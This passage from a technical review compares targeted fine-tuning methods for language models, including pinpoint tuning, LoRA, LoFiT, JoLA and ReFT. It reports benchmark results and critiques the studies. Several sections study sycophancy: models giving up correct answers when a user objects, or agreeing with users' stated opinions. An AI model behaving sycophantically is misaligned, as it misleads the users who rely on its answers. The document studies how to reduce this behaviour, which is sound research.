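Pinpoint tuning did better on both sycophancy measures in all four models, though the difference in truthfulness for Llama-2-7B is negligible. For Llama-2-13B, the truthfulness measure understates pinpoint tuning's advantage because it excludes questions the model got wrong from the start. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy before the objection from 49.0 to 34.3 per cent, and accuracy after the objection was 32.1 per cent, hardly better than the original model's 30.3. With pinpoint tuning, accuracy was 47.0 per cent before the objection and 47.6 after it.

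Some of the damage from full fine-tuning may come from the format of the model's answers. The fully tuned Mistral scored 8.2 per cent on StrategyQA, where guessing would be right about half the time because the questions are yes-or-no. Its answers were probably often in a form that the scoring did not accept.

In three Qwen models, full fine-tuning changed StrategyQA and GSM8K scores by at most 1.3 points, and in the largest, Qwen-72B, the two methods were within 1.2 points of each other on both sycophancy measures. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust. But they also fully fine-tuned the two smaller Qwen models at a tenth of the learning rate they had used for Llama-2, and the largest at a fifth. A lower learning rate might have preserved the Llama-2 models' scores as well.

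Pinpoint tuning processed 9.7 examples a second on Llama-2-13B, compared with 2.8 for full fine-tuning, but it ran for twice as many steps. Finding the heads to tune also requires a patched run for each of the model's 1,600 heads on every pair of conversations.

### Random heads and LoRA

Chen and colleagues tested whether the choice of heads matters by varying the number of heads they trained in Llama-2-13B and by training five random sets of 64 heads.

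| Trained part | Confidence | Truthfulness | Accuracy before objection | Accuracy after objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 18.9 | 49.0 | 30.3 |
| 8 highest-ranked heads | 23.8 | 37.5 | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| 16 highest-ranked heads | 55.2 | 69.0 | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| 32 highest-ranked heads | 70.2 | 76.8 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| 64 highest-ranked heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 47.0 | 47.6 |
| 64 random heads | 60.1 ± 7.4 | 74.1 ± 4.7 | 49.5 ± 0.4 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
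| 64 highest-ranked heads and one MLP block | 75.8 | 84.8 | 43.6 | 43.9 |

The random heads produced 84 per cent of the gain in confidence and 81 per cent of the gain in truthfulness, so correcting sycophancy does not require changing the heads that cause it. Choosing the heads still helps, since 16 chosen heads did nearly as well as 64 random ones, and the results for random heads varied widely between sets.

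This differs from the experiments on colour words and emotions, where editing random components usually had little effect. Flipping or removing a head can only change what it already contributes, but training can teach it something new, so a head that had no part in the apology can probably learn to counteract it. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained 64 heads they had selected for arithmetic. Confidence in the "Are you sure?" test rose from 0.1 to 20.1 per cent, but truthfulness rose by only 4.9 points.

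They also compared pinpoint tuning with two other ways of changing less of the model.

| Method on Llama-2-13B | Confidence | Truthfulness | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.6 | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
| DARE | 60.4 | 84.3 | 61.0 | 26.9 |
| LoRA | 70.0 | 79.7 | 66.0 | 37.9 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 71.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 |
| LoRA on the selected heads only | 86.3 | 86.2 | 66.7 | 36.9 |

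LoRA preserved general ability at least as well as pinpoint tuning without any search for heads, but it scored 7 points lower on truthfulness. At the rank of 16 that Chen and colleagues used, LoRA would train about 63 million parameters even if it were applied to every matrix in every layer, compared with 168 million in pinpoint tuning. Pinpoint tuning may therefore owe much of its advantage over full fine-tuning in side effects to making a smaller change, while the choice of heads makes the correction more effective and more stable. Chen and colleagues did not measure general ability after training random heads, which would test this explanation directly, but they found that such training left accuracy before the objection intact, at 49.5 per cent.

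DARE seems to contradict this explanation. It undoes a random 98.7 per cent of the weight changes in the fully fine-tuned model, which leaves as many changed parameters as pinpoint tuning does, yet the side effects remained. Chen and colleagues conclude that one has to identify the relevant components first. But DARE also multiplies the remaining changes by about 78 to compensate, so it reduces the number of changes while keeping the total change to each layer's output roughly the same. Comparing locations fairly also requires training the same number of parameters in each, as researchers have done when trying LoRA on chosen blocks for other behaviours.

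There is better evidence that attention heads are a good type of component to edit. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) made the same objection to Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, then trained probes to detect when a model was giving in. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6 per cent accurate and one on an MLP block was 97.3 per cent accurate. The researchers used the probes' directions as offsets and measured the models' accuracy after the objection.

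| Edit | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Random direction in heads | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Probe direction in MLP blocks | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 46.9 | 39.0 |
| Probe direction in selected heads | 53.6 | 49.3 |

The MLP blocks contained almost perfect information about sycophancy, but editing them hardly helped Llama and made Gemma worse. Editing the attention heads worked best, though in Llama it beat a simple prompt by only about one point.

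### Wrong answers that should change

A model that never backs down would score perfectly on confidence and truthfulness, but it would also keep its mistakes. The published figures for Llama-2-13B allow an estimate of this side effect. After pinpoint tuning, 47.6 per cent of final answers were right. About 40.8 percentage points were answers that had been right before the objection, and the other 6.8 were corrected mistakes. The model therefore corrected about 13 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 41 per cent before tuning and about 5 per cent after full fine-tuning.

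Some of the original model's corrections were probably luck, since changing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question sometimes leads to the right one. Still, the drop is large, and it happened even though the training conversations included examples of admitting a mistake.

Ma and colleagues studied the more important case, in which the user supplies evidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist objections using DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. On a fact-checking dataset, this training lowered the rate at which the model gave up correct answers by 32.9 percentage points. But it also lowered the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers, when given a passage supporting the right one, by 53.7 points. Training on examples of both resisting objections and accepting corrections avoided this loss on the same dataset, but did not solve the problem for every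 model and dataset. The heads and neurons behind the two behaviours overlapped substantially, so selecting components by their effect on yielding may also select ones the model needs to correct itself from evidence. Ma and colleagues did not test pinpoint tuning.

### Objections and stated opinions

Chen and colleagues also tested their tuned Llama-2-13B on questions about politics, philosophy and research on natural language processing (NLP), where the user states a view and the model has to choose an answer. Both methods reduced agreement with the user only slightly, from 83.5 per cent in the original model to 80.7 per cent after full fine-tuning and 81.3 per cent after pinpoint tuning.

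One possible reason is that objections and opinions act through different heads. Chen, Ying and colleagues (*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer, and added an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They patched each head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without involving an opinion.

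Heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects with and without an opinion (a correlation of 0.85), so they seem to output the chosen answer whatever the reason for choosing it. A few earlier heads mattered only when there was an opinion. Removing a few of these earlier heads eliminated most of the agreement and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Pinpoint tuning's search had no such control, so some of the heads it selected may just output the first word of whatever reply the model is about to give.

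When Chen, Ying and colleagues paraphrased the user's preferred answer, eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same. When they replaced the opinion with "Are you sure?", only four stayed the same, and the correlation across early heads was 0.27. Several of the heads specific to the objection carried the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it.

Different heads can't be the whole explanation, however, because full fine-tuning could change every head and did no better on opinions. The training data are a more likely cause, since the users in those conversations object without stating an opinion of their own. Differences between tests may also help explain why researchers disagree about where sycophancy is located. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists studies that located it in attention heads, activation directions and late layers.

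### Correcting neurons instead of heads

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, trained selected parts of the MLP blocks in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with pinpoint tuning as a baseline. To choose these parts, they used a sparse autoencoder to break activations into features, then trained a probe on features from several layers at once to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies. They translated the probe's weights back into the coordinates of the MLP block's input, which they call neurons, and kept the largest weights, which together made up 20 per cent of the total. This selected 3.2 per cent of the neurons in the smaller model and 2.8 per cent in the larger.

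O'Brien and colleagues describe each selected "neuron" as one coordinate of the vector that enters and leaves the block, unlike the hidden units that the emotion studies edited. During training, O'Brien and colleagues set the gradient to zero for all weights not connected to a selected coordinate. The loss also penalised divergence from the original model's predictions.

The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that matched the user's view, in per cent. Lower is better.

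| Method | 2B: NLP | 2B: politics | 2B: philosophy | 9B: NLP | 9B: politics | 9B: philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic data | 49.3 | 49.1 | 79.7 | 98.6 | 74.6 | 98.7 |
| Pinpoint tuning, 48 heads | 89.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 98.7 | 74.0 | 99.3 |
| Neurons from the autoencoder probe | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |
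| Neurons from an ordinary probe | 50.3 | 86.4 | 54.0 | 79.9 | 92.2 | 69.6 |

The neuron edit greatly reduced agreement on NLP and philosophy but increased it on politics, by 29 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. On a second benchmark, Syco-Bench, the edited models shifted their position less to match the user's. The score for this fell from 4.39 to 2.68 in the smaller model and from 4.25 to 1.80 in the larger. But the edited models accepted delusional statements more readily, and their delusion scores rose from 2.90 to 3.30 and from 3.00 to 3.43. Pinpoint tuning lowered these scores to 2.50 and 2.30.

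Pinpoint tuning had almost no effect on the opinion questions, as in the 2024 experiment, but the study did not compare heads and neurons fairly. O'Brien and colleagues trained the heads on Chen and colleagues' "Are you sure?" conversations, but trained the neurons on prompts in which the user asserts a false belief, which are much closer to the test. The study has no significance tests, no control with random neurons and no scores for general ability. Without those scores, the smaller model's results of almost exactly 50 per cent are hard to interpret. They could mean that the model ignores the user's view or that it always picks the same option.

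### Pinpoint tuning beside reinforcement learning

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) compared methods on SmolLM3-3B, using the same questions for each. They had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion, and then checked the drafts. They used 800 questions for training and 100 for the final test. They measured sycophancy as the percentage of questions on which the model's answer changed when the opinion was added.

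Their own method uses reinforcement learning and needs no correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". One part of the reward is higher for more accurate predictions of the group's answers. The other part is the logarithm of an answer's actual frequency divided by its predicted frequency, so it favours answers that are more common than predicted. If 75 per cent of the responses say "true" and the typical prediction is 60 per cent, "true" gets log(0.75/0.60), or about 0.22, and "false" gets log(0.25/0.40), or about −0.47. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

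For pinpoint tuning, Mytsyk and colleagues ran path patching on 128 questions, with and without the opinion, and selected 32 of the model's 576 heads. Setting these heads to zero reduced the preference for the sycophantic answer to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for 32 random heads. They then trained the selected heads with LoRA on 1,600 examples. As another baseline, they trained all the heads with LoRA on the same examples. Comparing the two comes close to directly testing whether it matters which heads are trained.

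They evaluated every method with two prompts. The first asks only for an answer, and they used it to train both LoRA versions. The second also asks for the prediction, and they used it for their own method. In the table, "changed" is the percentage of answers that changed with the opinion, before and after training. The accuracy columns show changes in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

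| Method | First prompt: changed | First prompt: accuracy with opinion | Second prompt: changed | Second prompt: accuracy with opinion | Second prompt: accuracy without opinion | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinpoint tuning | 24 → 3* | +19* | 27 → 19 | −12 | −15 | 0.11 |
| LoRA on all heads | 24 → 1* | +22* | 27 → 2* | +22* | +6 | 0.11 |
| GRPO without correct answers | 23 → 4* | +13* | 26 → 7* | +20* | 0 | 9.37 |
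| GRPO with correct answers | 23 → 5* | +17* | 24 → 2* | +22* | +2 | 6.85 |

Mytsyk and colleagues used one-sided z-tests for two proportions. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 166 tests, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5 per cent. After the correction, a result was significant if its p-value was about 0.023 or less. With the first prompt, the effect of pinpoint tuning was well below this threshold (z = −4.3 for changed answers). With the second, its reduction in changed answers was not significant (p = 0.10).

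The published tests were one-sided and could detect only increases in accuracy. With the second prompt, pinpoint tuning lowered accuracy on questions asked without the opinion from 91 to 76 per cent. The published test gives this change a p-value of 0.998, but a test for a decrease gives 0.002. Unreadable answers cannot explain the drop, because all 100 answers were readable after training.

The study did not test whether the differences between the methods were statistically significant. With the first prompt, pinpoint tuning and LoRA on all heads differ by only two questions out of 100. With the second, the difference between 19 and 2 changed answers gives a z of about 3.9 by the same kind of test, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that tuning only 32 heads on one instruction format teaches behaviour that does not transfer. LoRA on all heads was trained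 on the same format and its behaviour did transfer, so restricting the training to a few heads may be part of the problem. But pinpoint tuning also had twice the learning rate and did not train keys or values, and each method had only one training run.

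## Learning which heads to edit from a few hundred examples

Pinpoint tuning uses one procedure to find the heads and another to train them, and researchers have to choose the number of heads by trial and error. Three other methods try to determine both which heads to edit and how to edit them from a few hundred examples, while keeping the model's weights frozen. Inference-time intervention finds heads with probes and computes an offset for each. LoFiT selects heads by training and then trains the offsets, while JoLA learns the selection and the edit together. Where the effects of selection and editing can be separated, training the edit helped far more than choosing better heads.

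### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues ranked the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B by the accuracy of their truth probes on held-out answers and kept the best K. The examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. While the model writes an answer, the method adds ασθ to the output of each selected head at every new token. Here θ is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength of the edit.

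Li and colleagues tried a range of values and chose K = 48 and α = 15. A model can score perfectly on truth by always replying "I have no comment", so they also calculated a combined score by multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. With only 5 per cent of the questions to learn from, the head edit and full fine-tuning were about equal on truth alone but differed on the combined score. The figures are percentages.

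| Method | True | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 |
| Head edit | 49.1 | 43.5 |
| Prompt with example answers | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Prompt and head edit | 53.5 | 51.4 |

About 89 per cent of answers were informative after the head edit, compared with 77 per cent after fine-tuning (the second column divided by the first). A prompt with example answers did better than either, and combining it with the head edit improved results only slightly.

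To test the selection, Li and colleagues also shifted all 1,024 heads. At the best strength for each version, the combined score was 35.4 per cent with all heads and 42.3 per cent with selected heads. Selecting individual numbers from anywhere in the model, instead of whole heads, gave more true answers (55.3 per cent against 45.1) but a lower combined score of 39.2 per cent. It also disturbed predictions on ordinary text about seven times as much. They did not test randomly chosen heads.

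### LoFiT

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, replaced the probes with a short round of training on the task itself:

1. Give every head a vector A that starts near zero, so that its output becomes (1 + A) ⊙ z. Freeze the model and train only these vectors, with a penalty that pushes their entries towards zero.
2. Rank the heads by the length of A and keep the top 3 or 10 per cent.
3. Discard A. Give each selected head an offset v, so that its output becomes z + v, and train the offsets on the same examples.

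They tested this on Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B with three datasets. Besides TruthfulQA, they used MQuAKE, where the model has to reason from an invented fact in the prompt, and CLUTRR, where it works out family relationships from a short story. The training sets contained between 134 and 326 examples.

Their controls let us separate the choice of heads from the method for finding the offsets. The table averages the published accuracies over the three models and three datasets, with 3 per cent of heads edited.

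| How the heads were chosen | How the offsets were found | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 38.5 |
| Probes (inference-time intervention) | Computed | 47.6 |
| At random | Trained | 69.4 |
| Largest offsets after training all heads | Trained | 69.9 |
| Probes | Trained | 71.9 |
| Scaling vectors (LoFiT) | Trained | 73.4 |

Training the offsets instead of computing them added 24 points when probes still chose the heads. Choosing the heads with scaling vectors instead of probes added another 1.5. Training random heads gave 89 per cent of LoFiT's total gain, similar to pinpoint tuning, where random heads gave about four fifths of the gain. The choice of heads mattered most on TruthfulQA, where LoFiT's heads beat random ones by 2 to 12 points, and hardly mattered on CLUTRR.

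A stricter control uses heads that LoFiT selected for a different task. When Yin and colleagues trained TruthfulQA offsets on heads selected for another dataset, accuracy fell by as much as 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B it could fall below the accuracy with random heads. MQuAKE also needed its own heads in all three models, while CLUTRR did not. Two runs on the same task selected nearly the same heads, but the sets for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads. So the selection finds task-specific heads, though most of the improvement is possible without it.

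Some of the offsets decode into recognizable words. When Yin and colleagues applied the logit lens to one trained on CLUTRR, they got "parent", "father" and fragments of "ancestor". The offset is the same for every story, so it can't encode each story's answer. It probably makes family words more likely in general while the rest of the model selects the right one.

Yin and colleagues edited 10 per cent of the heads for the comparison with LoRA. The second group of datasets contains arithmetic problems and commonsense, science and reading questions.

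| Model and datasets | Original | LoRA | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, first group | 40.8 | 77.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2-7B, first group | 38.8 | 72.6 | 74.1 |
| Llama 2-13B, first group | 40.9 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama 2-7B, second group | 52.1 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2-13B, second group | 57.0 | 70.4 | 69.1 |

LoFiT and LoRA are within 1.5 points of each other everywhere, although LoRA trained 3 to 7 million parameters and the final LoFiT edits contain only 12,000 to 20,000. With 100 examples or fewer from CLUTRR or MQuAKE, LoFiT did better than LoRA. With 300 to 1,000 examples, they were about level.

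LoFiT also had smaller side effects. After LoFiT training on TruthfulQA, the chat version of Llama 2-7B averaged 60.5 per cent on three other question sets, compared with 60.0 before training, 58.8 after LoRA and 56.9 after inference-time intervention. Li and colleagues had found that inference-time intervention raised scores on the same three sets in the original LLaMA-7B, so its side effects seem to depend on the model.

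### JoLA's gates

Lai and colleagues objected that LoFiT's users must choose the number of heads in advance, and that the method selects heads by training a scale but then edits them with an offset. The second objection is reasonable in principle, but Yin and colleagues had tried selecting heads by the size of their offsets and got worse results (69.9 per cent in the table of controls, against 73.4).

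JoLA, short for joint localization and activation editing, gives every head a scale, an offset and a gate for each:

z' = (1 + gₘm) ⊙ z + gₐa

Here **1** is a vector of ones, m and a are vectors of 128 numbers, and the gates gₘ and gₐ are single numbers between 0 and 1. A head with both gates at zero is unchanged. Otherwise the model can scale the head, shift it or do both.

During training, each gate is a random number from a Hard-Concrete distribution. This distribution gives some probability to exactly 0, some to exactly 1, and spreads the rest in between. A count of open gates would change in jumps and provide no gradient, but the probability that a gate is open changes smoothly, so training can adjust it. The full loss is

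L = L_task + λ Σ [P(gₐ ≠ 0) + P(gₘ ≠ 0)]

where L_task is the usual prediction error, the sum runs over all heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the expected number of open gates. If two heads have gates that are open with probabilities 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, the penalty is 1.6λ. A gate tends to stay open only if its edit reduces the prediction error by more than the gate adds to the penalty.

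After training, JoLA drops any edit whose gate has an expected value close to zero and fixes each remaining random gate at its expected value. A gate with an expected value of 0.8, for example, adds 0.8a to the head's output for every prompt. Since the gates don't depend on the input, one can fold the finished edit into the output matrix and a bias, like any other constant edit.

All the gates start open, and most close by the end of training. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) report in *JoLA*, the slides for a conference talk, that the scaling gates close more often than the offset gates. This fits their separate finding that offsets improve performance more than scaling does. Giving the scale and the offset separate gates, instead of one shared gate, improved the scores on six tasks by 0.6 to 3 points.

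Lai and colleagues also compared attention heads with other places to edit and found that heads worked best. Editing heads and MLP blocks together did worse than editing one kind of component. Adila and colleagues analysed weight and activation changes and instead favour editing the output of the whole block, after attention and the MLP have both added to the residual stream. Their edits there consistently beat earlier activation edits.

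JoLA's selection method did much better than three borrowed from pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a network. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66 per cent with JoLA and about 51 per cent with each of the others. Removing the gates also lowered performance. But the published tests don't include gated edits on random heads, so it's unclear how much of JoLA's advantage comes from which heads it keeps.

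### Results with 200 examples per task

Lai and colleagues used 26 tasks: eight sets of commonsense questions, the 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro (a knowledge test with ten options per question), and four writing tasks. They trained each method on 200 examples per task. BLEU measures how closely the model's text matches a reference text, and the other columns show accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: commonsense | MMLU-Pro | BLEU | Qwen2.5-7B: commonsense | MMLU-Pro | BLEU |
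|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.7 | 40.0 | 12.6 | 78.7 | 37.2 | 14.0 |
| LoRA | 66.6 | 42.1 | 13.3 | 78.3 | 46.2 | 19.5 |
| BitFit (trains bias terms) | 63.1 | 35.0 | 9.3 | 69.3 | 28.7 | 13.5 |
| RED (scales and shifts MLP outputs) | 46.2 | 37.3 | 11.2 | 71.5 | 38.8 | 12.8 |
| RepE (computes offsets from contrasting prompts) | 63.6 | 35.5 | 8.5 | 69.9 | 29.2 | 12.2 |
| ReFT (trains low-rank edits) | 66.0 | 40.9 | 12.6 | 72.7 | 47.7 | 16.0 |
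| LoFiT | 56.2 | 27.8 | 11.9 | 69.9 | 43.1 | 12.3 |
| JoLA | 70.6 | 47.0 | 17.1 | 82.4 | 51.6 | 24.0 |

JoLA has the best average in every column. Lai and colleagues write that LoRA beat the earlier activation edits on all tasks. In these averages it did, except on MMLU-Pro with Qwen, where ReFT did better.

Some of the gains probably come from learning how to format an answer. An answer had to match the expected text exactly, and in one published example the original Llama repeated all the options. On the true-or-false questions in BoolQ, the original Llama scored 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. JoLA raised this to 62.2 per cent, but always answering "true" would score about the same, because about 62 per cent of the answers are "true". The effect is even clearer in a 1-billion-parameter Llama on WinoGrande, where each question has two options. JoLA raised its accuracy from 2.5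 to 49.3 per cent, so the model learned to give one of the two options but did no better than chance at picking the right one. LoRA reached only 29.1 per cent, so JoLA taught the format more effectively.

### Why the two LoFiT results disagree

In Lai and colleagues' comparison, LoFiT lowered Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 40.0 to 27.8 per cent, whereas Yin and colleagues had found LoFiT about as good as LoRA. They did not use MMLU-Pro, but the two studies share three datasets.

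| Accuracy (%) | Llama 2-7B, Yin and colleagues: original | LoRA | LoFiT | Llama-3.1-8B, Lai and colleagues: original | LoRA | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 48.3 | 59.8 | 59.3 | 42.8 | 63.4 | 56.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 45.9 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 59.6 | 70.1 | 57.1 |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 42.0 | 56.4 | 43.7 |

The amount of training data can't explain the difference, because Yin and colleagues trained on only 100 examples from each of these datasets. The test format explains part of it. Yin and colleagues' BoolQ prompt includes the passage that contains the answer, whereas the template Lai and colleagues published has only the question and options. Yin and colleagues also used base models for these tests, while Lai and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions, which a clumsy edit may damage more easily.

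The biggest difference is probably in tuning. Yin and colleagues chose learning rates separately for each model and dataset, using extra labelled examples. For CLUTRR they had 450 validation examples, more than the 300 they trained on. Lai and colleagues considered it impractical to tune every method on 26 tasks, so they ran each baseline with five settings and reported the average. For LoFiT, these settings used 32, 64 or 128 heads and a learning rate of 0.0005 or 0.005. Only six combinations are possible, so if the five settings were all different, at least two used the lower rate. That rate is a tenth of the lowest that Yin and colleagues chose for training offsets.

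But too low a rate would leave the model close to its original 40 per cent, so it can't explain a drop to 28. Some of the settings must have made the model worse. In physics, for example, LoFiT averaged 7 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten options, though scores in law, history and engineering went up.

LoFiT is therefore about as good as LoRA when it's tuned carefully for each task, but unreliable with a few fixed settings. This unreliability matters to anyone who has only 200 examples and none to spare for tuning. It also means the main table favours JoLA somewhat, because Lai and colleagues averaged over settings for the baselines, while the training details they give for JoLA describe a single learning rate.

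*You Only Pass Once* (2026) compared three activation edits on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation for a passage, varied by 22 points. It also compared LoRA with a ReFT-style edit on two tests. LoRA, with 3.5 million trained parameters, scored 78.5 and 79.5 per cent. The ReFT-style edit, with 1.2 million, scored 73.4 and 71.7 per cent, and the second score was below the unedited model's.

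### What happens with more data

JoLA's advantage over LoRA shrinks and then reverses as the training set grows. Lai and colleagues compared the two on SIQA and WinoGrande with up to 100,000 examples. JoLA was clearly ahead from 100 to 1,000 examples, level or slightly ahead from 5,000 to 10,000, and modestly behind from 20,000 upwards. This is likely because a small edit is less prone to overfitting a small dataset but also has less capacity to learn from a large one.

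### Parameters, computation and memory

An 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head's output has 128 numbers. An offset for every head is therefore

32 × 32 × 128 = 131,072 numbers

or about 0.0016 per cent of the model. The LoRA setting in Lai and colleagues' comparison trains 0.826 per cent, or about 66 million numbers, which is 500 times as many. JoLA trains a scale, an offset and two gates for each head, about 264,000 numbers in all (0.0033 per cent), and then drops most of them.

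Lai and colleagues give the share of parameters that LoFiT trains as 0.002 per cent in the text of their paper, 0.0002 per cent in a table and 0.0035 per cent in their slides. These figures roughly match counting an offset for every head, an offset for a tenth of the heads, and both a scale and an offset for every head, respectively. LoRA's share also depends on its settings. Yin and colleagues applied it only to the query and value matrices and trained 0.06 per cent of Llama 2-7B.

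Training offsets takes only around 1 per cent less computation than training LoRA, even though it adjusts 500 times fewer numbers. As a rule of thumb, running a model forward takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion for this model. Sending gradients back through the layers takes another 16 billion, and calculating the gradients of the weights takes 16 billion more. Full fine-tuning needs all three, for a total of 48 billion. Training offsets avoids the third but still needs the first two, because gradients must pass back from the output to the edited heads, so it takes 32 billion. LoRA also leaves the original weights frozen, and its 66 million numbers add only about 0.4 billion operations.

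The saving is larger if all the selected heads are in late layers, because the gradients can stop at the earliest selected head. If that head is halfway up the model, the total falls to about 24 billion. But LoFiT's first stage and JoLA's early training include every head, so the gradients must pass through nearly the whole model.

This arithmetic leaves out the time spent moving data. Pinpoint tuning processed examples about 3.5 times as fast as full fine-tuning, compared with the 1.5 times expected from operation counts. Full fine-tuning also stores and updates far more numbers, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

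The usual optimiser keeps a gradient and two running averages in memory for every trained number, which takes 12 bytes per number at full precision. That comes to about 96 gigabytes for full fine-tuning, 0.8 gigabytes for LoRA and 1.6 megabytes for offsets. The model's weights take up another 32 gigabytes with any method, so LoRA already achieves nearly all of the possible saving. Training also has to store the activations from the forward run, which grow with the length of the text. Yin and colleagues trained very few numbers, but BoolQ's passages are long, so they had to cut the batch from eight examples to four for Llama 2-7B and to two for Llama 2-13B to fit on a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

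Few measured times are available. JoLA took less than two hours on one A100 graphics card for most tasks with the 8-billion-parameter model, but Lai and colleagues give no comparable time for LoRA. A separate search for heads can add substantially to the total time. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025), a study of robot control, one method of choosing 20 heads took 58 minutes, and the fine-tuning then took 188 minutes.

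### ReFT and multimodal representation tuning

LoFiT's offsets are the same for every input. ReFT, or representation fine-tuning, trains an edit that depends on the input and applies it to the residual stream instead of to single heads:

h' = h + Uᵀ(Wh + b − Uh)

Here h is the stream at one position. The rows of U are a few perpendicular directions of length one, and Uh gives the coordinates of h along them. The edit replaces these coordinates with new values, Wh + b, and leaves the part of h perpendicular to the directions unchanged. For example, if h = (2, 5, 1), U has the single row (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 1, 0) and b = 1, the new value is 5 + 1 = 6, and the edited stream is (6, 5, 1). Training sets U, W and b, but the researcher has to choose which layers and token positions to edit.

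*Re-Imagining Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2025) applied this edit to LLaVA, in a version whose image encoder and language model had not yet been trained together. The method, multimodal representation tuning, edits three places:

- all the image tokens in every layer of the image encoder except the last, whose output LLaVA doesn't use
- the output of the projector that connects the encoder to the language model
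- the first few and last few text tokens in every layer of the language model

The training set had 191,105 examples, so this experiment does not test learning from little data. The main measure was MME, a benchmark that adds up scores on 14 kinds of question about images. The last column is the average accuracy on seven other datasets.

| Method | Trained parameters (%) | MME | Other datasets (%) |
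|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1,110.8 | 52.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 1,587.3 | 66.6 |
| LoRA | 0.63 | 1,393.7 | 61.2 |
| MixLoRA (combines several LoRA additions) | 0.85 | 1,509.6 | 63.3 |
| ReFT, language model only | 0.03 | 1,473.3 | 62.9 |
| Multimodal representation tuning | 0.03 | 1,580.4 | 64.9 |

The edit came within half a per cent of full fine-tuning on MME with 21 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA. But the researchers chose the number of directions by MME score, and the edit's 1,580.4 was the best result from that search. The score fell to 1,505.3 with eight directions in both the image and text edits, and to 1,452.1, below ReFT, with four for images and eight for text. Results on the other datasets were mixed. On SNLI-VE, which asks whether an image supports a statement, LoRA scored 44.6 per cent and the edit 33.3, slightly below the original model.

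The best version edits only the first and last few text tokens, but nearly every layer. Editing all the text tokens lowered the MME score to 1,233.9. Using fewer layers also lowered it, to 1,468.2 with every second layer and 1,329.8 with only the first. The best version's success is therefore not evidence for concentrating an edit in a small part of the network.

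## Training only the heads that handle images or motion

Unlike multimodal representation tuning, two newer methods train only selected heads. Selective LoRA changes only how a quarter of the heads process image tokens, and HeadLight trains 72 heads in a model that controls robots. Selective LoRA roughly matched ordinary LoRA, and HeadLight beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Both studies also trained randomly chosen heads, which gave 83 per cent of the improvement in the Selective LoRA study and 71 per cent in the HeadLight study.

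### LoRA on image tokens only

LoRA's addition to a weight matrix gives each token its own correction, so one can apply the correction to only some tokens. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) applies it only to image tokens. Text tokens receive no correction of their own, but they attend to the image tokens, so the change still affects the answer.

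Luo and colleagues' method, Image-LoRA, also changes only the value matrices. In an attention head, the match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the first token attends to the second, and the second token's value is the content that the head copies. Changing an image token's value directly alters what a text token takes from it in that layer, while changing the image token's query has no effect on this. Training the keys alone gave the worst results of the five combinations they tried.

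They choose the heads by gradient, in three steps:

1. Attach a rank-1 addition AB to the values in every head, where A is random and B starts at zero. The model's output is unchanged at this point.
2. Run the training examples forwards and backwards once, with the addition active only on image tokens.
3. Score each head by the squared length of the gradient for its B, summed over the examples.

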